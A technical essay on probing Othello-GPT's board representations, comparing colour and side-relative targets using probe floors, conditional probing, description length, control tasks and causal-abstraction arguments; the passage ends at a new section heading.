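| C5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | black | 1 | mine |
| C6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | white | 0 | theirs |
| D4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | black | 3 | mine |
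| D5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | white | 4 | theirs |

Both formulas use the same F, which is the hard part to compute because it requires working out which lines every later move closed. The formulas differ only in that colour depends on whether the disc was placed at an odd or even move, while the relative state depends on whether it was placed an odd or even number of moves ago. Garg found that the two targets are also about equally easy to guess without tracking flips. Simple features of the move list predicted colour with 80% accuracy and the relative target with 81%.

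The relative state arguably takes slightly more computation, because it depends on both s and whether t is odd or even. But the parity of t is the same for the whole board, and Baldwin's probe for the side to move suggests that such a network represents it anyway.

Colour is also more stable, since a disc's colour changes only when the disc is flipped. A program that keeps a board in memory and updates it after each move would therefore have fewer entries to change. But Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't compute recursively. To update the board one move at a time, it would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has 8. It has to work out much of the board afresh at every position, so stable labels probably save it little work.

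Passes don't make colour easier to work out than the side-relative label either. The move list doesn't mark them, and telling which player placed a disc at move s requires knowing whether the number of passes before s was odd or even. Telling whether that player is also the one about to move requires knowing the same about the passes since s.

Neither target, then, is closer to the input in a way that makes it the obvious starting point. Colour seems basic to people because they see the discs, and the relative state seems derived because researchers compute it from a board they have already labelled by colour.

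### Distance and squared distance

Nanda and colleagues discuss a similar case from physics, which they credit to Wattenberg. Imagine a network with a perfect model of the physical world. At some point it computes the gravitational force between two objects, which by Newton's law is

force = G · m₁ · m₂ / d²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and d is the distance. A researcher finds a unit in the network whose activation equals d². One can call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. From this they conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

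The example shows that whether the unit counts as "linear" depends on the target. Both descriptions of the unit are correct, and they state the same fact. The target d² is preferable here because the next step of the calculation divides by d². A network that stores d² can use it directly, while one that stores d has to square it first. This difference exists whether or not anyone is studying the network, so naturalness need not depend on the observer.

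The natural form of a variable can still vary within a single network. If the same network also predicts how long a journey takes at constant speed, that calculation needs d, not d². But the natural form then depends on the calculation, and an observer can be wrong about it. Nanda and colleagues reason this way in a footnote, where they call the relative encoding sensible for the model because play in Othello is symmetric, which is a fact about the game rather than a choice of how to look at it.

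Their remark is more useful as a warning about method. Researchers have to pick a target before they know what the later layers compute, and they tend to pick the one that seems natural to them. In Othello that target was black versus white, and using it led the original study to report a nonlinear representation.

The comparison with distance also understates how misleading a wrong target can be in the case of XOR. Suppose distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a researcher fits a straight line to predict d from d². The line explains 15/16, or about 94%, of the variation in distance, so the researcher would probably conclude that the network represents distance linearly, with some noise. With XOR and equally common cases, a linear rule explains none of the variation, so choosing colour instead of the relative state as the target makes a nearly complete record of the board look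 almost absent.

Philosophers of measurement have argued over a similar example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, everyone agrees that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, or between metres and inches, is a convention. Converting between these scales only involves multiplying by a constant and sometimes adding another, so a linear probe with a constant term would predict either equally well. Squaring is a bigger change, and it is less clear whether that is also just a convention.

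People normally add lengths by laying rods end to end, so rods of 3 and 4 inches make 7. The philosopher Brian Ellis proposed laying them at right angles instead and taking the distance between the free ends as their sum. By Pythagoras's theorem, that distance is 5 inches. For the numbers to add up on this scale, each rod must be assigned the square of its usual length, since 9 + 16 = 25. The measurement theorists Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky agreed with the proposal, but *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement* (published online in 2022) argues against it, on the grounds that switching from one way of combining lengths to the other changes more than the numbers.

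*Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement*, a thesis on the same subject, adds that even if the resulting units, called "dinches", do measure length, adopting them would require "a new science" because they conflict with the invariance principles of current physics. On this view, being able to convert between two scales doesn't make them equally good, since one may fit the other laws of physics much better. In a neural network, the weights of the later layers take the place of those laws. They determine whether a stored quantity is already in the form the next step needs.

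## How much of the score the target itself supplies

If the relative target itself supplies most of the score, a probe trained without the network, using only a few simple facts computed from the list of moves, should predict "mine" and "theirs" much better than "black" and "white". Garg made this comparison in *How High Is 0.6?* as one of several checks on well-known probing results.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

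Garg argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning. An accuracy of 80% is impressive if nothing simpler gets above 50%, but not if the move number alone gets 80% too. Garg therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the accuracy reached from a declared set of simple input features without using the network at all. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

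U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe matches the simple features and 1 when it recovers everything the input determines. U is negative when the probe scores below the floor. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board.

Some published results do badly on this test. Probes on the activations of the language model Llama-2-Chat identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and it reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores are weak evidence of what the model computed. If the objection to the relative target were right, Othello should have a similarly high floor, close to 99%.

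### Features that leave out the flips

For Othello, Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 random games. With 64 squares per position, this gives 512,000 cases. Garg used 60% of the games for training, 20% for choosing between probes and layers, and 20% for testing, so no game appeared in more than one part.

The floors use three sets of features, each containing the one before:

1. The move number and the position of the square.
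2. Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the last move.
3. Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

None of these features accounts for flips. The third set describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Suppose Black continues the example game C5, C6 by playing C7. The white disc on C6 is now between two black discs, so it turns black. It is White's turn, and the third set still records that White placed a disc on C6 two moves ago. A readout based on this record gives "white" for the colour target and "mine" for the relative target, and the flip makes both answers wrong.

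For each set, Garg fitted linear and nonlinear readouts and kept the best. These are the floors, in percent:

| Features | Best readout, colour | Best readout, relative | Linear readout, colour | Linear readout, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move number and position | 62 | 62 | 56 | 56 |
| 2. Also recent moves | 66 | 66 | 60 | 57 |
| 3. Also who placed each disc | 80 | 81 | 76 | 80 |

Nanda and colleagues had a baseline much like the one in the first row. They used 60,000 games to find the most common state of each square at each move number. Guessing that state every time gave an accuracy of 61.8%.

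The best floors for the two targets are almost identical, but they would be nearly equal whatever the network stored. All three sets include the move number, which determines the side to move unless someone has passed. A flexible enough readout that can predict one label can therefore predict the other by swapping its answers on White's turns.

A linear readout can't swap its answers in this way, so the last two columns are a better test of whether relabelling makes the task easier. The targets tie on the first set of features, colour scores 3 points higher on the second, and the relative target scores 4 points higher on the third. Even on the third set, the relative floor is only 80%, far below the network's score.

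### Comparing like with like

Garg also reports a comparison in which every readout is linear, using the third set of features. The final column is this report's own subtraction:

| | Colour | Relative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 76.2% | 80.3% | 4.1 points |
| Linear probe on the network | 74.5% | 98.6% | 24.1 points |
| Headroom | 23.8 points | 19.7 points | |
| U | −0.07 | 0.93 | |

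For the relative target, the calculation is

U = (98.6 − 80.3) / (100 − 80.3) = 18.3 / 19.7 = 0.93

Changing the target raises the floor by about 4 points and the network's score by about 24. So at most a small part of the improvement comes from the relative labels being easier to predict from simple features. The other roughly 20 points depend on what the activations contain.

That extra information has to concern flips, because the third set of features already records who placed each disc. On occupied squares, the best readout of those features gets the relative state right 65% of the time. The linear probe on the network is wrong on 1.4% of all squares, so even if all of those errors fell on occupied squares, it would be right on roughly 97% of them. Both use the same relative labels, so the labels can't explain the gap, and the network must have computed the results of most flips.

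Garg gives two values of U for the linear colour probe, −0.30 and −0.07. The first compares the probe with a floor from a nonlinear readout, so it partly measures the difference between linear and nonlinear readouts. The second compares it with a linear readout of who placed each disc, and shows that the probe does about as well.

Even so, the activations contain much information about colour. Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered 45% of the headroom above the best floor. The best nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues reached 98.3%, which gives a U of about 0.91 against Garg's floor of 80%. Garg's linear relative probe has a similar U, 0.92, against the best floor for its own target. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test games, but it shows that a nonlinear probe for colour can also reveal that the network tracked the flips, while a linear probe needs the relative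 target to do so.

### How the choice of features affects the floor

The third set of features records whether the player about to move or the opponent placed each disc. This makes the relative target easier than colour for a linear readout. If a disc has never been flipped, the feature already gives its relative label, but getting its colour requires the XOR. If Garg had recorded whether Black or White placed each disc, the linear floor would probably have been higher for colour and lower for the relative target. The 4-point difference between the floors may therefore come from the features rather than the targets. If so, relabelling alone simplifies the task even less than the subtraction suggests.

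A richer set of features could also raise both floors. Garg points out that features approximating flips would do this, such as one that marks a disc as having probably changed colour if later enemy moves surround it. If such features brought the relative floor to 90%, the linear probe's U would fall from 0.93 to 0.86, and at 95% it would be 0.72. The network would still add something, but less of its contribution could count as tracking flips.

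Past some point, though, raising the floor no longer tests the target. A program that simulates every flip sets the floor at 100% and leaves no headroom, although the network would still have had to do the same computation. The floor is useful only if its features leave out the computation in question, and Garg's third set leaves it out cleanly for this purpose.

Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at any probe scores and reporting several nested sets when no single choice is clearly right. In Othello the conclusion holds across all three sets. The linear relative probe recovers 96% of the headroom above the first and second sets and 92% above the third, while the linear colour probe falls from 33% to 24% and then below zero.

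### Conditional probing

Subtracting the floor from a probe's score can miss information that the network has computed. If a network's activations contained only the results of flips, and not who placed each disc, a probe on them might score below the floor even though they contain exactly what the simple features lack.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a way around this. They train one probe on the baseline features B alone and another on B together with the activations H. The result is the difference between the two scores:

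gain = Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros replace the activations. The second probe always has the baseline features, so its score doesn't depend on whether the activations also encode them.

The choice between ordinary subtraction and conditional probing can change a conclusion. In the language model ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself already supplied.

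Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, with the third set of features as the baseline and linear probes throughout:

| | Colour | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Features and activations | 76.7% | 98.9% |
| Gain | −0.1 points | 18.0 points |

These scores for the features alone differ slightly from the floors above because Garg fitted a separate probe for each square to get these scores, but a single readout for all squares to get the floors. With both methods, a linear probe gains nothing from the activations when the target is colour, but gains almost all of the available headroom when the target is relative.

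A gain of zero means that the activations add nothing a linear probe can use. Hewitt and colleagues make this dependence on the probe explicit. For a family of probes V, they define the uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing R as

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) over probes f in V

where f(Y | R) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The usable information in R is the amount by which seeing R lowers this uncertainty. Ordinary mutual information, which allows any function at all, would be no use here. The list of moves already determines the board, so no set of activations could contain more information about the board than the moves do.

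In the idealised disc from the algebra, the activations store r and p along separate directions. Without the activations, the disc's colour is uncertain by 1 bit. Under the definition, how much of that bit is usable depends on V. The best linear probe still gives even odds, so the usable information is zero, while a probe with a hidden layer gets every case right, so the usable information is 1 bit. For the relative target, both families extract the full bit.

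This also limits what conditional probing can show about the XOR. With the side to move, p, as the baseline, conditional probing measures how much the activations add about colour once p is known. In the idealised case, this is still zero for linear probes, because they can't multiply by p. A fair test has to allow the multiplication, for example by letting the readout swap black and white on White's turns.

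Garg adds the ceiling to this method because a raw gain can mislead when the data change. In a separate experiment, small transformers estimated an effect from several simulated studies. On a different kind of data, the conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The networks recovered about 95% of the headroom on both kinds of data, so the lower gain didn't mean that the representation had become much worse. Correcting for headroom changes little in Othello because the two targets have similar headroom.

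### How many examples each target takes

A probe that has to learn an XOR should need more examples than one that doesn't, so the amount of training data gives a second way to measure what relabelling saves. Garg had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used. This small sample hurt one readout much more than the other:

| Readout | Garg's sample | Best score in the earlier studies |
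|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, colour | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, relative | 98.6% | 99.6% |

The nonlinear colour probe scores about 9 points lower than its best result elsewhere, and the linear relative probe 1 point lower. The studies also differed in how they designed and trained their probes, so the amount of data may not explain the whole 9-point gap. But Garg's nonlinear probe nearly matched the linear probe on the relative labels, so the extra difficulty comes from colour and not from a general weakness of nonlinear probes on small samples.

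Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this kind of effort into a measurement. Imagine that a sender knows the activations and the labels, while a receiver knows only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, the online code, the sender transmits them in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length is

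L = t₁ · log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p(correct label) over all later labels

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. The first block costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per label in Othello, because there is no trained probe yet. After that, a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate early, so its length is related to the area under the learning curve.

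Final accuracy can hide large differences in this effort. Voita and Titov probed a layer of ELMo for parts of speech, and then for tags they had assigned to words at random. Accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones.

Garg didn't compute code lengths for Othello, and results at a single sample size give only one point on each learning curve. But the scores suggest that a nonlinear probe would need a noticeably longer code for colour than a linear probe would need for the relative target.

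Code length can also measure how much information the relabelling adds. Suppose the sender and receiver both know whose turn it is. The sender can then transmit the colours by sending the relative labels and one instruction, to swap black and white on White's turns. The instruction takes a few bits and is sent only once for all squares and games, so the colours take barely more bits to send than the relative labels. The original nonlinear probes were not given this instruction and had to learn the swap from examples. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the original study trained 64 independent classifiers, one for each square, so each had to learn the swap separately.

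So the relabelling may save the probe many training examples, but it supplies only one short rule and none of the flips.

### Untrained networks

A probe on an untrained network gives another baseline. This network has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same moves, but its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about Othello. If the target or the probe supplied most of the score, a probe on this network should score nearly as high as a probe on the trained one.

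For the colour target, Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones on a network with random weights. The linear probes' error rates ran from 26.7% to 28.9% depending on the layer. Li and colleagues expected probes on this network to beat a constant guess, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The best linear score, 73.3%, is almost exactly the 73.4% expected from recognising the empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest. Training the network improved the best linear score by only about 6 points, but the best nonlinear score by nearly 24.

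The matching result for the relative target would bear directly on the objection, but the only candidate is hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues include a row labelled "Randomized" for a linear probe on an untrained network, with values between 33.9 and 37. The caption of the table in their preprint describes the values as accuracies. But an average of about 47% of squares are empty, so always answering "empty" would do better. (Li and colleagues give the error rate of that constant guess as 52.95% in their main text and as 47% in a footnote; counting the discs supports the first figure.)

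A properly trained probe should at least match a constant guess. The row may contain error rates, as the tables in the original study do. The accuracies would then be 63% to 66%, slightly above the 61.8% from always guessing the most common state. Alternatively, the probe may have failed to train, since random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. Neither explanation fits perfectly. Even 66% is well below the 71% to 73% that linear colour probes reached on an untrained network, and recognising the empty squares should help equally with both targets.

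Nanda and colleagues also don't specify which labels they used for this baseline. If they used relative labels, the row counts against the objection on either reading, because the same labels and the same kind of probe gave at most 66% on the untrained network and 99.6% on the trained one. If they used colour labels, the row doesn't test the objection. Training linear probes for both targets on one untrained network, with the same games and the same split, would remove the ambiguity.

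## When free choice of target makes a linear fit worthless

On any network, trained or not, a researcher who is free to choose any target can find one that a linear probe predicts without error. A floor doesn't measure how much of that freedom the researcher had.

### A perfect target for every direction

Choose any list of 512 weights w, for example at random. Let h(x) be the network's activations at some layer after the moves x. Define a target T by

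T(x) = +1 if w · h(x) > 0, and −1 otherwise

The same moves always produce the same activations, so T is a function of the game, just as colour and the relative state are. A linear probe with weights w answers by the sign of w · h(x), and it agrees with T on every game, including games nobody has played yet. The proof doesn't depend on Othello or training, so it works equally well for a network with random weights. The existence of some linearly readable target is therefore no evidence about any particular network.

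Testing on held-out games doesn't reveal the trick, because the probe's fit to T isn't an accident and holds however much data we add. Suppose a researcher instead labels each position by flipping a coin. With 512 positions or fewer, and linearly independent activations, the equations w · h(xᵢ) = yᵢ have a solution for any labels yᵢ, so a linear probe can fit all the coin flips. With 1,024 positions in general position, a counting theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a linear probe can fit exactly half of all possible yes/no labellings. With 4,700, about the size of Garg's training sample for each square, the share is below one in 10⁷⁰⁰, so a linear probe would almost certainly fail to fit the coin flips.

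### Which restrictions exclude it

A researcher could require that the target's definition not mention the activations. The relative target meets this requirement, because a program that replays the game can compute it. T as written does not, but anyone can copy the network's 25 million weights into a program that computes T from the moves alone. The requirement therefore also needs to limit the definition's length.

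The relative target can be defined briefly, by the rules of Othello and an instruction to swap the labels on White's turns. Li and colleagues gave a similar reason for probing the board. It is a nonlinear function of the moves, but a program to compute it is easy to write. Defining T, by contrast, requires w and the weights of every layer below it.

Short descriptions are also few, since there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ of at most k bits, and this limits accidental fits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant that gives the number of samples needed to make such accidents unlikely:

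m = (1/ε) · ln(|H| / δ)

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the chance of being misled. Suppose a researcher tries 2⁶⁴ targets, trains a probe for each, and keeps any target whose probe makes no mistakes on separate test positions. With ε and δ both at 1%, about 4,900 independent positions are enough. Searching through many targets is therefore a manageable risk if the researcher lists them without using the activations.

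But even if a target is easy to state and linearly readable, training may not have put it there. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests a transformer for the steps of the usual formula for one digit of a number N in base B, ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. Linear probes recovered N/Bᴰ and its rounded-down value with a mean R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit, but probes could also recover the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree before the transformer was trained.

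Fixing the target before training the probe would stop a researcher from adjusting the labels to fit the result. Nanda and colleagues chose their target after linear probes had failed on colour, so the replication by Hazineh and colleagues is better evidence, because nobody had tailored the labels to that network's activations. T would face a harder test under the same procedure, because its labels are defined by a random direction in one network, and there is no particular reason for a second, separately trained network to store them along any direction.

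Testing a probe on new inputs, such as new boards, is informative only when the labels are defined independently of the activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on networks that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on inputs like its training data, from strong decodability, where the same probe also works without retraining after researchers change the inputs in a controlled way. If the robot's target object was always a red mug, a probe for the target's position may just have learned to find red mugs. Nanda tested for strong decodability by applying a probe trained on Black's turns to White's turns, and the relative target passed fairly well. But T passes every such test perfectly, because its labels change whenever the activations do.

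Boards that no legal game can reach are harder to use because the network receives only moves. To represent such a board, a researcher has to feed the network an illegal game or edit its activations. Editing the activations also tests whether later layers respond to the change.

Another check is to test how many separate directions carry the target. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that a linear probe's accuracy in layer 5 fell from 99.4% to 33% when the two directions it used for each square were removed and the probe was retrained. If the relative state were readable merely because 512 dimensions leave room for almost anything, the retrained probe should have found other directions that worked. The 33% is below the roughly 47% that always answering "empty" should score, so it may be an average over the three labels. But the check doesn't exclude T, because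 removing w also leaves a new probe nothing to find if the activations vary independently and equally in all directions.

### Changing the bit in the XOR

A more demanding restriction is that close variants of the target should fail. If what matters is the presence of an XOR in the labels, XORing colour with bits other than the side to move should work too. Write b for any yes/no fact, as +1 or −1, and define the variant target on an occupied square as

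v = c · b = r · p · b

When b is the side to move, p · b = 1 and v = r. When b is always +1, v is colour, the one variant known to fail. No published study appears to have tested a wider set of variants on Othello-GPT, but some cases can be settled by algebra alone.

Column parity is one of them. Let b be +1 in odd columns and −1 in even ones. For any single square, b never changes, so v is either colour or colour with the two names swapped. Each square has its own probe, and swapping the label names doesn't change a probe's accuracy, so the accuracy for v must equal the accuracy for colour, despite the added XOR. By the same reasoning, XORing the relative target with column parity would leave its 99.6% accuracy unchanged, although the resulting labels look very contrived. Column parity would be a real test only for a readout that shared its weights across squares.

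Another choice is a random bit for each game. The network never receives this bit, so on a new game any probe, linear or not, can at best recognise the empty squares and guess v for each disc, with a 50% chance of being right.

The case where b marks the half of the game (+1 up to move 30 and −1 afterwards) needs an experiment. The table compares two hypotheses. The first is that the network stores r and p each along its own direction. The second is that the activations are so rich that a linear probe can read most XORs of facts available to the network.

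| Bit XORed with colour | If the network stores r and p | If most XORs are readable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (colour) | near 75% | near 99% | 74.5% to 79.6% |
| side to move (relative) | near 99% | near 99% | 98.6% to 99.6% |
| column parity | same as colour | same as colour | follows from the algebra |
| random bit per game | about 73% | about 73% | follows from the algebra |
| half of the game | about 73% to 75% | near 99% | not run |

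Linear probes fail on colour, which already counts against the second hypothesis because colour is an XOR of two facts they can read. An experiment that XORs the half of the game, b, with c would show whether that failure is typical. The researcher should first check that a linear probe can read b, because otherwise a low score on the XOR would be uninformative. Using r instead of c would give a closer match to colour, because r · b, like r · p, is a product of two facts that linear probes can read.

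It may be worth comparing the size of the probes' weights as well as their accuracy. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), a linear readout can recover both a single input feature and the XOR of two features, but the published coefficients imply that the XOR needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Standard training methods that penalise large weights would favour the single feature. A low score on a variant could therefore partly reflect the penalty, so a researcher should also run the probes without one.

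The closest variant, which Nanda and colleagues in effect ran, uses move parity instead of the side to move. Passes are too rare to affect the overall score much, but after an odd number of passes the two targets give every disc opposite labels, so one target should fit almost every disc and the other almost none. The network's high rate of legal moves right after a pass suggests that it identifies the correct player, which would favour the side-to-move target.

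### Control tasks measure the probe

The best-known safeguard in the probing literature addresses a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know when a probe has learned a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Their main example was labelling words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

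selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results on the first contextual layer of ELMo were, in percent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved the probe's performance on the real task but made it much better at memorising. Control tasks still change conclusions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have declared object colour decodable in all six models it tested, based on a two-layer probe, if it had not also run a control task.

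For Othello, this concern applies mainly to the original nonlinear probe. It doesn't address the choice of the relative target, because the control score depends on the probe, the activations and the set of labels, but not on what the real labels mean. For example, T is a meaningless target, but its accuracy is 100%, so no target with the same number and mix of labels can have higher selectivity.

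Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that fixing one label per word makes the control unlike language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for the control only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that random labels measure only the probe. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the study suggested that the method learned little by itself.

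A control task for Othello would have the same problem. Whole games almost never repeat, so a researcher would have to assign the random labels to something that does, such as the square just played. There are only 60 such squares, and the activations have 512 dimensions. If the activations still encode the last move, a linear probe could learn any assignment of labels to squares, and selectivity would be close to zero even for a target the network stores.

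### Conditions on the whole network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires both the probe and the labelling rule to be simple, and they add conditions meant to rule out trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same labels, "emergent" if no comparably simple function of the output does, and "causal" if it helps determine some aspect of the output that varies.

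The first condition matters because raw data can already contain an impressive model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations, so a network trained on those counts would get no credit for containing one. For Othello, the condition is that no linear function of the moves gives the relative state. Garg's linear floor is far below the score from the activations, which supports this claim for simple features of the moves. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the trained network with a random one. That comparison remains unclear for the relative target.

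The second condition is that a linear probe on the network's 60 output scores should fail to recover the board. It probably would fail, since the scores mostly separate legal moves from illegal ones, and different boards can allow the same moves. This would be easy to measure.

T can meet all three conditions. If w comes from a middle layer, T may not be a linear function of the moves or of the output scores, and editing the activations along w may well change the predicted moves. The vaguer requirement that the labelling rule be simple does exclude T.

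### The same freedom in causal experiments

Unrestricted choice can also make causal experiments trivial, even though the researcher edits the activations. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for an alignment map that translates the network's activations into those variables. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the part of the activations that the map assigns to one variable from the second run into the first. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output then changes as the algorithm predicts.

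Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, this test can succeed for any algorithm on any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
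5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. The authors defend the second and third assumptions as realistic for language models but acknowledge that these assumptions can fail.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The 410-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia began to learn this after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached almost perfect intervention accuracy throughout training, even when the model's weights were random. A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training.

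T has a linear readout and free labels, while the theorem leaves both the map from the activations and the algorithm free. Either kind of freedom makes success uninformative. If the theorem's assumptions hold for Othello-GPT, unrestricted maps could align it equally well with a program that stores discs as black or white and with one that stores them as mine or theirs. The proof no longer works if the maps must be linear, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason to require this unless one already assumes that networks store information linearly.

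They suggest that generalisation may help. When they tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. But maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even on untrained models, so ordinary held-out data is also too easy a test here.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and still defend the approach. They agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. A map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do that.

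One of their examples has the same structure as the Othello case. Two circuits each receive two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. With +1 for "equal" and −1 for "different", the first circuit computes e₁ for the first pair, e₂ for the second, and the answer y = e₁ · e₂. The second circuit computes e₁ and y directly from the four objects and has no variable for e₂. Since e₂ = e₁ · y, a single XOR translates the second circuit into the first. Geiger and colleagues say the second circuit implements the first in the minimal sense, but they acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really use the first one's method. To reproduce the effect of setting e₁ in the first circuit, a researcher has to change two mechanisms in the second.

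So even a translation as short as one XOR can obscure how a system works. Editing Othello-GPT would show a similar difference. If it stores r and p, adding one fixed vector to the activations would change a disc from mine to theirs on either player's turn. Changing a disc from black to white would require adding that vector on Black's turns and subtracting it on White's.

### Rocks, waterfalls and who does the work

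Hilary Putnam raised an older form of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through seven different physical states, s₁ to s₇, between 12:00 and 12:07. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as required. Like T, this definition bases its labels on what the system happened to do.

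Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementation requires more than a matching history. The system must also be disposed to move from state A to state B under other circumstances, and to make the automaton's other transitions even if they never occurred. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this. But Chalmers also shows that a system meets the stronger requirement for any automaton without inputs if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. He eventually settles on automata whose states have several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through on a particular run.

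T meets Chalmers's reliability requirement, since its labels would be right whatever moves had been played. For Othello, his reply adds the requirement of separate parts. A probe that works for one square may be a curiosity, but the relative target fits 64 squares at once under one rule.

Aaronson instead asks which part of a system does the computation. Searle and others had suggested that a waterfall could count as playing chess if its initial and final states were suitably labeled. To use the waterfall to choose a move, Aaronson points out, someone would have to translate the chess position into a state of the water and translate the final state back into a move. He conjectures that any program that chooses moves this way could be replaced by an equally good one that never uses the waterfall and needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the computation that chooses the move happens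 in the translation.

He takes the remedy from complexity theory. To show that one problem is as hard as another, researchers translate between them. The translation is informative only if it is too weak to solve the problem by itself. The encoding also matters, because factoring numbers would be trivial if they were already written as products of primes.

For Othello, the hard problem is working out the flips. Reading colours from Othello-GPT takes a linear probe for the relative state and one XOR per occupied square, always with the same bit. Simulating the flips directly means checking the lines that run from each new disc. Over a full 60-move game, those lines contain 1,348 squares in total, and each check depends on earlier flips.

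Both calculations are tiny for a computer, so removing the network is a more informative test. In Aaronson's example, the chess program would play just as well without the waterfall. Without Othello-GPT, the readout would have only the side to move and the position of the square. Garg's best readout from such facts scored only 62%, even when it also had the exact move number. The linear probe can't compute the board from the moves alone either, because the board is a nonlinear function of them.

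By Aaronson's criterion, translating between relative labels and colours doesn't keep track of the board, because one XOR per square is too little computation to simulate the flips. This is true in both directions, so we can't use the criterion to tell which of the two forms the network itself uses.

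## XORs that can be read linearly though the network may not use them

In some language models, linear probes can read the XOR of two seemingly unrelated facts. If trained networks often make XORs readable by accident, "mine or theirs" could be one of them, and a linear probe's 99.6% accuracy on the relative target would be weaker evidence than it looks.

### A disagreement about language models

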